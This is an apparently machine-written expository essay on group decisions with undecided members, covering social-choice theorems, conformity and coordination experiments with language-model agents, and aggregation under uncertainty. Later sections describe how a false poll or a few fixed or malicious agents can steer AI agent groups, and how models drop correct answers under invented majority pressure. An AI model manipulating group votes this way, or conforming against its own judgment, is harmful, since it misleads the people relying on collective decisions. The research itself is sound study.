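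Undecided members who follow the group therefore still affect the decision, and their votes can overturn a simple majority of those who have a view. They cannot overturn an absolute majority, because when more than half of all members prefer x to y, y cannot win against x, and every equilibrium ranks x above y.

### Groups without an equilibrium

An absolute majority on every menu is hard to reach when most members are decided. Suppose five agents have complete rankings of the drug-dose policies. Two rank x over y over z, one ranks y over x over z, and two rank z over y over x. These rankings are single-peaked on the line from permissive to restrictive, and pairwise majority rule ranks y over x over z, with each comparison decided by 3 to 2. But on the full menu x gets two votes, y one and z two, so no policy has an absolute majority. Since nobody is undecided, expectations about the group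 cannot change any votes, and there is no equilibrium. If the two agents who favour x were instead undecided between x and y, y would be undominated for three agents and the group could rank y over x over z.

This example is not in Borah and colleagues' paper, but it follows from the exact condition and shows how much the vote on larger menus matters. A group could instead vote only on pairs and use the resulting ranking to choose from larger menus. With an odd number of members, this weaker kind of equilibrium exists exactly when the absolute majorities contain no cycle. Any ranking that agrees with all of those majorities is then an equilibrium, because the undecided supply the missing votes. The five agents would have an equilibrium ranking with y on top, but Condorcet's profile would still have none. Borah and colleagues note that the same equilibrium can be defined for other voting rules,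 and leave open how much indecision those rules would need.

In *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, Crès and Tvede (2025) require only one stable option, which no more than half the voters would give up for any particular alternative. In their model, undecided voters support the status quo rather than follow a ranking. Options are points in a space with one dimension for each policy issue, and the changes that a voter would support from a given point lie within a cone. The angle between the cone's axis and its edge can be up to 90° for ordinary preferences and shrinks as the voter becomes less able to compare options. If this angle is below 45° for every voter, a stable option exists however many issues there are. With two issues, an angle below 60° for every voter is enough.

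Surprisingly little vagueness is enough to narrow the cones that far. In one of their illustrations, each voter wants a policy close to her ideal but sees every option as a blurred region. She supports a change only if every point in the new region is closer to her ideal than every point in the old one. A blur with a radius just over 7% of the option's distance from her ideal brings the angle below 60°. By the same formula, just over 17% brings it below 45°.

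The top option of an Arrowian social equilibrium is always stable in Crès and Tvede's sense, because there is an absolute majority whose members prefer no other option to it. But a stable option need not be the top option of such an equilibrium. In the single-peaked group, policy y is stable, but different majorities support it against x and against z, and most of the agents prefer some other policy to it. A developer who needs one defensible policy can therefore find it with much less indecision in the group than a developer who needs a consistent choice from every menu.

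The theorem does not cover members with cyclic preferences. An agent with a cycle over all three policies has no undominated option on the full menu, so the first stage leaves it nothing to pick. Heitzig's rules can include such an agent. One could also let it abstain from menus on which it has no undominated option while still counting it as a member. The proof still holds, although the abstention makes an absolute majority harder to reach. This extension is an inference from the proof, not a published result.

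Language models' sensitivity to the order of options may cause more trouble. The equilibrium assumes that each agent's preferences stay the same from one menu to the next. If an agent's preferences depend on how a menu lists the options, an option that is undominated for it on a large menu may be dominated on a smaller one, so the last step of the proof fails.

The theorem also treats indifferent and undecided members alike, since neither has a strict preference. An indifferent member loses nothing by following the group, but an undecided member who does so votes for an option she never judged to be as good as the alternative.

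### Related models of social influence

Economists had already modelled this kind of influence without a vote. In *Choosing on influence* (Cuhadaroglu, 2017), two people consult each other only about options they cannot compare on their own. Suppose the first prefers x to y, the second prefers z to x, and neither has any other preference. Choosing from all three, the first person rules out y, consults the second about x and z, and picks z. The second rules out x but gets no help with y and z, because the first cannot compare them either, so both remain acceptable.

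Each person here consults the other's fixed preferences rather than the other's choices. This avoids circularity, so no equilibrium is needed, but the other's preferences may not settle the matter, whereas a group ranking without gaps always does. Cuhadaroglu also sketches versions for larger groups, in which people follow the others only when all of them agree, follow one particular person, or follow whoever is the expert on the options being compared. The expert version might suit AI agents with different specialities, since an undecided agent would only have to know whom to ask, not predict a vote.

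It is hard to tell from choices alone whether one person is following another. In Cuhadaroglu's model, an inconsistency in one person's choices is evidence of influence and reveals something about the other person's preferences. But if two people always choose alike, they may have the same preferences, or one may have none and copy the other. Two people's choices can also fit the model perfectly when neither has influenced the other, as when one shopper shortlists groceries by healthiness and then picks the cheapest, while another shortlists by price and then picks the healthiest. Anyone who tried to infer from AI agents' votes that the undecided were following the group would face the same difficulty.

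In *Democracy and Interdependent Preferences*, the philosopher Frederic Schick (1972) proposed that a democracy should look for "social equilibria of preference" instead of counting the preferences people happen to have. In his account, decided people can be influenced too. One of his characters, Jones, is convinced that elected school boards will make a bad situation worse, but he prefers them to appointed boards because he believes most people do.

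People can hold such preferences because others hold them too. Schick recalls that New York used to hold parades on Fifth Avenue on minor holidays, which blocked traffic when the holiday fell on a weekday. People grumbled but put up with the parades because they thought New Yorkers approved of them, and much of that approval consisted of other people putting up with them. The decision to stop the weekday parades was widely praised. Schick concludes that a democracy does not have to honour preferences that people hold only reluctantly and because of one another.

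His worry applies only partly to Arrowian social equilibria, because members in that model never vote against their own preferences. If more than half of New Yorkers had preferred a free street to a parade, the parade could not have won. But if most of them had been unable to compare the two, the parade could have won because everyone expected it to. The approval would then have been as hollow as in Schick's example, except that the voters would have had no contrary preference to suppress.

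More recent models give social influence a different role. *Choice via Social Influence* (Borah and Kops, 2018) reverses the two stages, so that a person considers only options she associates with one of her reference groups and then picks the one she likes best. *Preferences and Social Influence* (Fershtman and Segal, 2018) gives each person core preferences that never change and behavioural preferences that depend on those of other people. Decisions follow the behavioural preferences, so influence can override a person's settled views. *Behavioral Influence* (Cuhadaroglu, Masatlioglu and a co-author, 2023) models people who choose probabilistically and respond to what they see others do, and shows that the equilibrium is always unique.

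*The Effects of Social Pressure on Fundamental Choices* (Giarlotta, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also uses an expectation about the group, in a model of once-in-a-lifetime decisions such as how much education to get. A person first discards any option if another is at least as good for her and at least as close to what her group does now, and better in at least one of these respects. She makes the final choice later, when she also considers what she expects the group to choose in future. The group therefore affects her shortlist as well as her final choice. The paper shows that this can leave her worse off, because she may have discarded an option that looks desirable by the time she decides.

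Nobody appears to have applied the Arrowian social equilibrium to AI systems. The closest idea is in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which reverses the usual direction of social choice theory by constructing one individual's preferences from many social patterns of approval and disapproval. It then examines what Arrow's theorem implies for that individual. Here, a dictator would be a single pattern that settled the individual's choice in every situation. Borah and colleagues' model combines both directions, from members to group and from group to members.

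A developer could use the equilibrium for a group of AI agents in two ways. If the agents report which options they consider undominated, a coordinating program can build the ranking from the top and cast the undecided agents' votes for them. No agent then has to predict anything, and the equilibrium works as an ordinary voting rule, although the program needs a way to choose when several options qualify for the same place. If the agents vote independently, every undecided agent has to arrive at the same ranking before the vote. The theorem shows that there is a ranking they could all rely on, but it does not provide a way to find it.

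## When expectations about the group's choice are wrong or divided

In an Arrowian social equilibrium, every undecided member correctly foresees how the group will rank the options. Borah and colleagues make this part of the definition, as economists usually do with equilibria, so their theorem does not cover members who expect the wrong ranking or who expect different rankings from one another. The four cases below cover such members, but they are inferences from the definition, not results from the paper. The cases differ only in what members expect. In each, a member still votes for whichever of her undominated options she expects the group to rank highest.

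### Many rankings that confirm themselves

Suppose five agents must choose among the drug-dose policies x, y and z, and all are undecided about every pair. If they all expect the group to rank x over y over z, they vote for x on every menu that includes it, and for y against z. The group's choices then match the ranking they expected. Any of the other five possible rankings would be self-fulfilling in the same way. With four options there would be 24 such rankings, and with ten there would be 3,628,800.

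The agents' preferences don't favour any one of these rankings over another. Two groups with identical members could settle on opposite rankings, and both would be in equilibrium, with each group's expectation proving correct.

Groups with many preferences can have the same problem. When several options on the full menu are undominated for an absolute majority, the ranking built in the existence proof can start with any of them. So if the group has an equilibrium, each of these options comes first in at least one. In the earlier example with five agents and four plans, the equilibrium ranking was c over b over d over a. But a is also undominated for three of the five agents on the full menu, and a over c over b over d is another equilibrium. Plan a can therefore come first or last, depending on what the agents expect.

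### Overruling the only stated preferences

Suppose two of five agents prefer x to y and the other three are undecided. If the undecided agents expect x to win, it wins 5 to 0. If they expect y to win, y wins 3 to 2, although no agent prefers it. Simple majority would have chosen x by 2 to 0.

Only an absolute majority for x guarantees that y won't win. Suppose that in a group of 101, 50 members prefer x and the other 51 have no preference between x and y. If those 51 all vote for y, it wins by 51 to 50 even though nobody prefers it.

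How bad this is depends on why the other members have no preference. If they are indifferent, choosing y makes some members worse off and nobody better off. If they are undecided, the unanimity rule leaves x and y unranked, so choosing y is not clearly a mistake. But it is still hard to justify choosing y over x when everyone who voted for y did so only because they expected others to.

Schick thought that preferences based on mistaken beliefs need special consideration in a democracy. That safeguard would not help here, because the undecided agents are right that y will win.

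Voters can fall into a similar trap even when they all want the same thing. *Aggregation of Antagonistic Contingent Preferences* (Deng, Tao and Wang, 2024) describes a large group of landlords voting on a housing tax. They all want to accept the tax if it raises rents and reject it if it lowers them. Each landlord has private evidence about which it does. If the tax raises rents, 90% of them have evidence that it does. If it lowers rents, only 40% have evidence that it raises them. If they all voted according to their evidence, they would almost always get the result they want. But if everyone votes to accept whatever their evidence, no single landlord can change the result, so nobody has a reason to vote differently. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which each person's choice is best given everyone else's.

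Deng and colleagues use a stricter standard that also considers what groups of voters could gain by switching together. The unanimous vote fails this standard, since all the landlords would do better if they all followed their evidence. The standard helps less with the five agents, because the two who prefer x need one undecided agent to join them, and that agent would gain nothing by its own preferences.

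### A wrong expectation that produces a cycle

In an earlier three-agent example, agent 1 ranks z last and is undecided between x and y, agent 2 ranks y over z over x, and agent 3 ranks z over x over y. The only equilibrium ranking, y over z over x, depends on agent 1 expecting y to beat x. Suppose agent 1 instead expects x to beat y.

| Menu | Agent 1 expects y to beat x | Agent 1 expects x to beat y |
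|---|---|---|
| x, y | y wins 2 to 1 | x wins 2 to 1 |
| y, z | y wins 2 to 1 | y wins 2 to 1 |
| x, z | z wins 2 to 1 | z wins 2 to 1 |
| x, y, z | y wins with 2 of 3 votes | one vote each, no winner |

The group now has a Condorcet cycle because of one guess about one pair, although no agent has voted against its own preferences.

Agent 1 would also find it hard to learn from this mistake. It expected x to beat y, and x did. Any ranking with x above y must get at least one of the other two results wrong, but agent 1 has its own preferences on those pairs, so it doesn't need to predict their results. If it expects the last winner of each pair to win again, it will keep voting for x over y and the cycle will continue.

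Many wrong expectations do no harm. In the group with two supporters of x and three undecided agents, y wins only if all three undecided agents expect it to. If only one of them does, x wins 4 to 1, and that agent learns it was wrong.

### Divided expectations

Undecided members may also differ in what they expect the group to choose. Suppose three agents are undecided about everything. The first expects the group to rank x over y over z, the second y over z over x, and the third z over x over y. They vote exactly like the three members in Condorcet's profile, which produces the same cycle. These agents disagree only about what the group will do. Discussing the merits of the policies would not necessarily help, and any of the three rankings would have worked if they had all expected it.

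If each of the three agents instead expected a ranking drawn at random from the six, their votes on pairs would form a cycle one time in 18. On the full menu, they would vote for three different policies two times in nine. In a large group with random expectations, each policy would get about a third of the votes on the full menu, so an absolute majority would be very unlikely.

A group can choose consistently even if its members' expectations differ. If more than half of a completely undecided group expect the same ranking, their votes decide the choice from every menu, and the group's choices follow that ranking. The other members' expectations are wrong, so this is not an equilibrium as Borah and colleagues define it, but the group is just as consistent. Groups in which more members are decided may have less room for error, as in the three-agent example, where the outcome depended entirely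 on agent 1.

### Polls and announcements

A developer could give all the undecided agents the same expectation by publishing a poll before the vote. This, too, is an inference from the definition. Suppose the poll counts only the preferences of decided agents and reports the simple majority on each pair. With two supporters of x and three undecided agents, it shows x ahead by 2 to 0. The undecided agents then expect x to win, and x wins by 5 to 0, which is the equilibrium that agrees with the only stated preferences.

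It can also help in the example where agent 1's mistake caused a cycle. The decided agents prefer y to z by 2 to 1 and z to x by 2 to 1, and they split 1 to 1 on x against y. The only ranking that agrees with both majorities is y over z over x, which is the group's equilibrium. But the developer would have to publish this ranking as well as the counts, because the counts alone show a tie between x and y, the one pair where agent 1 needs guidance.

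A poll of decided agents gives no guidance when no agent is decided. It also fails when the decided agents' votes cycle, as they do for the three agents who each rank a single pair. All six rankings are equilibria for that group, so somebody has to pick one on other grounds. Some groups, such as the earlier five agents with complete single-peaked rankings, have no equilibrium to announce.

Polls also give power to whoever publishes them. In a completely undecided group, the publisher can announce any ranking and it will come true. If two agents support x and three are undecided, a publisher who falsely reports that y is ahead makes y win 3 to 2, and the result then seems to confirm the poll. Someone would have to compare the poll with the decided agents' own reports to detect the lie. Even so, no poll can overturn an absolute majority whose members vote as they prefer.

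The agents who answer the poll also get some of this power. If 100 agents are undecided and one reports that it prefers x to y, x wins by 101 to 0. That seems reasonable if that agent knows something about the matter, but there is no way to determine from the poll whether it does.

A developer could limit the publisher's discretion by fixing in advance what happens when the poll gives no ranking, for instance by drawing one at random from the equilibria. The agents then have to trust only the draw. They must all see the same draw, because their expectations would be divided again if each agent drew its own ranking.

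### Predicting a choice without communication

Agents might not need a poll if they could work out what the others will choose. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate often manage this by settling on an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models for this ability. They used 28 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had put to about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Depending on the version of the instructions, respondents had to choose an answer, guess what a randomly paired partner would choose, or try to match the partner's choice. The researchers ran each question 90 times per model, with the answers in three random orders.

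They measured success by the probability that two randomly chosen respondents give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so that random answers score about 1. Their main analysis covers seven open-weight models, which did better than people when they simply had to choose. When the models had to guess or match, they did roughly as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where people relied more on culturally familiar answers and the models favoured central options.

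The models did best, relative to people, when they weren't trying to predict anyone, which suggests that they often match because they are similar rather than because they foresee each other's choices. Reasoning for longer did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then picked the first option in a randomly ordered list. If undecided agents did this, their expectations would be divided whenever their prompts listed the options in different orders.

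The models became much better at matching when a prompt asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, and they equalled or surpassed people on both sets of questions. Asking for the most salient option had little effect. A shared instruction is therefore not enough unless agents also interpret it the same way. Aharon and colleagues show mathematically that if one player finds the first of two equilibria much more salient and the other player finds the second more salient, the two have no common focal point. If they share both a sense of what is salient and a random tie-breaker, they almost surely have one.

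Matching a single partner is also a different task from predicting a majority. Two respondents can match fairly often even if no option has an absolute majority. But if they match more than half the time, some option must have one, because the chance of a match is at most the share of the most popular option, plus a small correction in small groups. None of the questions tested whether a model could predict a complete ranking, or whether it had a preference that it would have to set aside.

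### Conventions learned from experience

Agents can also learn what to expect by interacting repeatedly. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested this with groups of 24 agents, all running the same model. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if the letters matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its last five interactions, but its prompt did not mention that it belonged to a larger group.

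For all four models, groups settled on a single letter, and for three of the models they did so by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement. The letters were interchangeable, much like self-confirming rankings, and a shared history was enough to select one.

However, a bias in the agents' behavior influenced which convention the group adopted. In one version, Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M. They picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. In their third interaction, they picked it 56.3% of the time, and groups then tended to settle on M. Agents responded differently to histories that were mirror images of each other. After failing to match twice, an agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 84.8% of the time, while one that had played Q and then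 M went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. A developer who tested single agents before their first interaction would not have found this bias.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2, depending on the model and the letter. In the 48-agent group used for Llama 3, 2% is about one agent. A few agents with a fixed choice can therefore sometimes redirect a group that has no stake in the outcome. That could help when undecided agents have overruled the only stated preferences, but it could also let one stubborn or malicious agent decide for everyone.

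Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents developed conventions on their own. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and most identified it as a coordination game and repeating a successful choice as the best move. The models may therefore have been reproducing material about such games from their training data. They were less successful at predicting how the whole group would converge, though many did so correctly.

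In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that the models took "globally" to mean between two players. When asked whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. If agents had always stuck to their first successful letter, the whole group would also have found it harder to agree, because different pairs would have started with different letters.

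Whoever is right about the training data, these agents reached agreement by adapting to one partner at a time, not by forecasting the group's choice. Learning from experience is therefore a plausible source of common expectations, at least where agents meet repeatedly and gain from matching. An undecided agent voting once on a new plan has no such experience to learn from. All four models also date from 2024 or earlier.

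### Following a visible majority

It is easier to follow a majority that one can see. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two equivalent opinions at random. At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's current opinions and chose again. Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. For nearly all the models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

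P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority. Suppose the group is split 60 to 40, so that m is 0.2. With β = 1, an agent joins the majority about 60% of the time, which only keeps the split as it is. With β = 3, it does so about 77% of the time and the majority grows.

In a stable state, agents who see the current split must reproduce it, so m = tanh(βm). When β is greater than 1, this equation has two solutions besides an even split, one favouring each opinion. With β = 2, for example, about 98% of agents end up with the same opinion. These majorities are self-confirming, like those of the undecided agents above, except that the agents now make random errors.

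A group of 50 agents needs a β of about 2 to agree completely within a reasonable time, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. For most of the models, β fell as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that agreement became impractical above about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o, while β for Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed well above the threshold even with 1,000 agents.

They attribute the limit to the social setting, because the models did about equally well on simple counting tasks regardless of list length. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues instead that the limit is one of perception, and that agents recognise a 75 to 25 split at any group size but miss narrow majorities in long lists. If so, a poll that reports totals should work better than one that shows every agent's answer.

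The closest evidence on undecided agents comes from newer models. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, to fill a blank in each of ten sentences, 100 times per sentence. One sentence described a café's soup as "surprisingly ____." The models then chose between words in a multiple-choice question, first alone and then after reading that other participants, whom the researchers had invented, had all picked the word the model had chosen less often.

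| Question pairs the model's most frequent word with | Average shift towards the participants' word, with ten participants |
|---|---|
| Another word it had written at least 5% of the time | 49 points |
| A word it had never written, close in meaning | 30 points |
| A word it had never written, partly similar in meaning | 24 points |
| A word it had never written, far in meaning | 0 points |

For words the model already used, even one invented participant produced a shift of 22 points, and increasing the number from five to ten made little difference. A publisher could therefore sway such agents with a very small false poll. With ten participants, the shift ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

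This pattern resembles the two-stage choice in Borah and colleagues' model, in which the group influences a member only among options she has not already ruled out. But a language model that writes one word 70% of the time and another 20% may be undecided between them, indifferent, or answering noisily despite preferring the first. The shifts towards words it had never written are also ambiguous, because a model may not think of a word but still find it acceptable when it appears on a list. A direct test would first use the small-improvement test to check for indecision, then show the agent a poll and record both its vote and the ranking it expects from the group.

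The usual definitions of conformity do not make this distinction either. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines conformity as giving the majority more weight than an agent's private evidence justifies. It expresses this as a higher probability of adopting the majority's view than the agent would have without the majority's influence. An undecided agent that follows the group meets the second description, even though it had no view to abandon.

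Agents that do have a view sometimes abandon it, which the equilibrium rules out. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong one. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when the prompt told them to reason first. These were judgments of fact, and preferences may be firmer or weaker. But if the same rates held for votes, an option preferred by an absolute majority could lose, even though such a majority is supposed to protect it. Suppose 55 of 101 agents prefer x, and everyone expects y to win. If 13.3% of the 55 switched, x would keep about 48 votes and lose. At 6.7%, x would keep about 51 and barely win.

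Who answered a poll also matters. When Soffer and colleagues assigned models to a meaningless "Group Blue", the models adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time if the other participants were also blue, but only 4.2% of the time if they were green. Averaged over this and two other kinds of group label, adding one participant from the other group who gave the correct answer raised the rate at which models followed their own group's wrong answer from 16.7% to 21.4%. Reasoning removed most of these effects. Where they persist, a poll that names its respondents' groups could give undecided agents different expectations even if they all read the same numbers.

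## Combining undecided preferences under uncertainty

A member may be undecided because she does not know which option will bring about what she wants, and several estimates of the probabilities seem plausible to her. Or she may know the probabilities but find several ways of valuing the results acceptable. Each estimate or valuation gives a ranking of all the options, and she is undecided between options that these rankings order differently. Economists have used this structure, without considering expectations about the group's own choice, to work out what a group must believe and value if it is to respect what its members agree on.

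### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved the basic result in 1955 for members without gaps. The options are lotteries, which give each possible outcome a known probability. The members and the group all rank lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If every member considers one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. Harsanyi showed that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' functions,

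u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where no weight θ is negative, at least one is positive, and the constant γ makes no difference to any ranking.

Unanimity constrains a group's ranking more when the options include lotteries. Suppose x gives Ann a utility of 10 and Bob 0, y gives Ann 0 and Bob 10, and z gives each of them 4. With only these three options, the group could rank z first without going against a unanimous preference. But a coin flip between x and y is worth 5 to each of them, so both prefer it to z, and the group must value it at least as highly as z. Since the group's value for the flip is the average of its values for x and y, it cannot rank z above both.

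The theorem does not determine how large the weights should be. The scale of each member's utility function is arbitrary, so choosing the weights requires the comparisons between people that Arrow rejected. The theorem does not contradict Arrow's, because the group's ranking of two options depends on members' utilities, which also reflect how members rank lotteries over other options.

### Members with several utility functions

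Mira judges the drug-dose policies by helpfulness and safety. We can represent her preferences with a set of utility functions: one that counts only helpfulness, one that counts only safety, and every mixture of the two. She considers one lottery at least as good as another only if every function in the set gives it at least as much expected utility.

This description fits a wide range of incomplete preferences. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) covers lotteries with finitely many possible results, drawn from a finite or countably infinite list of outcomes. A transitive ranking of such lotteries fits the description if it meets a continuity condition and if mixing any two lotteries with a third, in the same proportion, does not change how the two rank. With uncountably many outcomes, some rankings that meet these conditions do not fit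 it.

Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon extended Harsanyi's theorem in 2015 to members who each have a set of utility functions. The group may also have several utility functions. If it respects unanimity, each of its functions is a weighted sum of functions, one from each member's set. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) restate this result in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*.

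The weights may differ among the group's functions, which makes the conclusion much weaker than Harsanyi's. A group could keep all of Mira's functions and all of Ravi's, with each function giving the other member no weight. It would then rank one lottery above another only if both members did, which is the unanimity rule. Unlike Harsanyi's group, a group whose preferences may have gaps doesn't have to settle how much each member counts.

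*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) assumes even less. Members' preferences may have gaps, members may treat some goods as infinitely more important than others, and there may be infinitely many members. The paper represents each member's evaluation by something like a list of scores instead of a single number, so that one evaluation can be neither higher nor lower than another. If a finite group meets the paper's four unanimity conditions, its evaluation is a sum of its members' evaluations. One of these conditions assumes that an undecided member has a veto. If a single member is undecided between x and y and everyone else considers x at least as good as y, the group must not consider x at least as good as y.

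A group can respect ordinary unanimity and still ignore some of its members' doubts. Suppose everyone on a panel is torn between helpfulness and safety, as Mira is. If the panel judged policies by helpfulness alone, it would still respect unanimity, because any policy that all members consider at least as good as another is also at least as helpful.

Kurata and Nakamura prevent this with a dual condition, under which the group must not consider x at least as good as y if no member does. When x is more helpful and y is safer, nobody on the panel considers x at least as good as y, so the group cannot judge by helpfulness alone. They prove that a group meets the condition exactly when, for every way of picking one function from each member's set, the group's set contains a weighted sum of the functions picked. The proof assumes that all the members' functions agree on the strict ranking of at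 least one pair of outcomes. If all members have the same set of functions, the two conditions together require the group to have that set too.

### Members with several estimates of the probabilities

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, study members who are unsure about the facts. Each member has a single utility function u and a set P of probability distributions that she finds plausible. She considers option f at least as good as option g if and only if

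Eₚ[u(f)] ≥ Eₚ[u(g)] for every p in P,

where Eₚ is the expected value under p. Economists call these Bewley preferences, after Truman Bewley. Someone with such preferences can compare any two certain outcomes. She is undecided between two risky options when one does better under some plausible distributions and the other does better under others.

Danan and colleagues assume that the group also has Bewley preferences and that, for each member, there are two outcomes that she ranks and everyone else is indifferent between. They prove that if the group respects unanimity, its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and every distribution it uses must be plausible to every member with positive weight. The group can therefore give every member positive weight only if they all find some distribution plausible (a common prior).

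In one example, the French government puts the chance of severe global warming under some policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. A European body that gives weight to both has to use probabilities between 40% and 50%, so its range is narrower than either government's.

Now suppose Ann puts the chance of some state of the world at 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob puts it at 0.2 to 0.3. A project that affects only Ann pays her 45 if the state occurs and costs her 55 if it does not. It breaks even at a probability of 0.55, so Ann considers it better than nothing under all her estimates, and Bob is indifferent. Unanimity then requires the group to consider the project at least as good as nothing, so if the group gives Ann any weight, it cannot treat probabilities below 0.55 as plausible. Projects that break even closer to 0.6 rule out everything below 0.6, and similar projects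 that affect only Bob rule out everything above 0.3. No probability is left, so the group can respect unanimity only by giving one of them no weight.

A very confident member has a lot of power under this rule. Suppose nine AI agents put the chance that a plan will fail at 10% to 50%, and a tenth puts it at exactly 40%. If the tenth agent has any weight, the group has to use exactly 40%. If an eleventh agent puts it at exactly 30%, the agents have no prior in common, and at least one of them must have zero weight. When every agent gives a single number, all the numbers must be identical, which economists had already proved for members with complete preferences.

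Ranges often overlap. Danan and colleagues note that this happens naturally when members have different but consistent evidence, or when they all start from one model they do not fully trust.

### Spurious unanimity

Ann and Bob can agree on a bad bet because they disagree about the facts. Suppose Ann gains 10 and Bob loses 11 if the state occurs, and Ann loses 11 and Bob gains 10 if it does not. Ann expects to gain between 1.6 and 5.8, and Bob between 3.7 and 5.8, so both want the bet. But their utilities add up to −1 either way, so a group that weights their utilities equally would reject the bet whatever it believed about the state.

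This is spurious unanimity. Ann and Bob want opposite outcomes and have opposite beliefs about what will happen, so they both want the bet. Neither would want it if they accepted the other's probabilities.

Danan and colleagues therefore weaken the unanimity condition so that it covers only options whose outcomes all members value alike, up to the scale of their utilities. For example, two policies might each lead only to an outcome that everyone considers good or one that everyone considers bad. When everyone prefers the same policy, they all think it is more likely to bring the good outcome. The condition no longer covers the bet, because Ann and Bob value its outcomes differently.

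Under the weaker condition, the group's utility function is still a weighted sum of the members' functions, but its beliefs are much less constrained. Each distribution the group uses must be a weighted average of distributions that members find plausible. In the example of Ann and Bob, the group may use any probability from 0.2 to 0.8, including 0.5, which neither finds plausible. In the European example, the permitted range widens from 40–50% to 10–60%.

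A group may use all or only part of the permitted range of beliefs. Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong earlier proposed a criterion that uses the whole range, for members with precise beliefs. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) points out that this criterion leaves some policies unranked, because the group can rank one policy above another only if it prefers that policy under every belief in the range.

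Other economists use different criteria to exclude spurious agreements. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler count unanimity only when the outcomes depend on events to which all members assign the same probability. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler require, in addition to unanimity, that a single probability distribution could justify the choice for everyone it affects. Ann and Bob's bet fails that test, because Ann needs a probability above 52% and Bob needs one below 48%.

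### Agreeing to withhold judgment

Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, apply their dual condition to Bewley preferences. They argue that people who withhold judgment have some reason to, and that ordinary unanimity ignores this reason. If nobody is willing to say that x is at least as good as y, the group should not say so either.

This modest-seeming condition leads to a more severe impossibility than ordinary unanimity does. Suppose each member cares about some pair of outcomes to which the others are indifferent. The group can then give weight to more than one member only if all the members with weight share a single distribution. If the members instead share a range of distributions, the group must adopt one member's utility function, even though nobody disagrees about the facts. Ordinary unanimity would let the group give every member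 weight in that case.

In one example, Ann and Bob are politicians comparing a reform with the status quo, which both value at 0. The reform's effects depend on which of two states occurs, and both politicians put the chance of the first state between 0.2 and 0.8.

| | First state | Second state | Expected utility at 0.2 | Expected utility at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30 | −70 | −50 | 10 |
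| Bob | −70 | 30 | 10 | −50 |
| Average | −20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

Ann does better under the reform if the probability is above 0.7, and Bob does better if it is below 0.3. Each finds some probability in their own favorable range plausible, so both withhold judgment. Neither considers the status quo at least as good as the reform, so under the dual condition the group may not either. Yet the average utility of the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that weights Ann and Bob equally has to prefer the status quo whatever it believes about the states. If the weights are unequal, rescaling the payoffs can create the same conflict.

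Kurata and Nakamura consider this agreement spurious too. Ann and Bob have the same range of probabilities, but they reach the same conclusion by relying on opposite ends of it. We can tell that the agreement is spurious without comparing Ann's utility with Bob's, because no single probability makes the reform attractive to both. We would have to compare their utilities to claim that the reform is worse for the group, because in either state one politician gains and the other loses.

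Both impossibility results also assume that the group has one utility function and can therefore rank any two certain outcomes. The unanimity rule satisfies both the ordinary and the dual condition by definition, whatever the members believe. It leaves the reform and the status quo unranked, along with any two certain outcomes on which Ann and Bob disagree.

### The range of beliefs left to the group

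The same repair applies to the dual condition, so the group has to respect it only where members value the outcomes alike. Suppose the reform now gives both Ann and Bob a utility of 30 in the first state and −70 in the second. Ann again puts the chance of the first state at 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob at 0.2 to 0.3. Ann's expected utility runs from −10 to 10, and Bob's from −50 to −40, so neither considers the reform at least as good as the status quo.

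The weakened version of ordinary unanimity would still let the group settle on a probability of exactly 0.8, which gives the reform an expected utility of 10. The group would then adopt a reform that Bob opposes and Ann is undecided about. The weakened dual condition rules this out by requiring that, for every combination of distributions, one from each member, the group finds some weighted average of them plausible. If the combination is 0.6 from Ann and 0.3 from Bob, the group's range has to include at least one value from 0.3 to 0.6.

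The table shows what the conditions require in four cases, each with two states. In the last two columns, the conditions apply only to options whose outcomes the members value in the same way.

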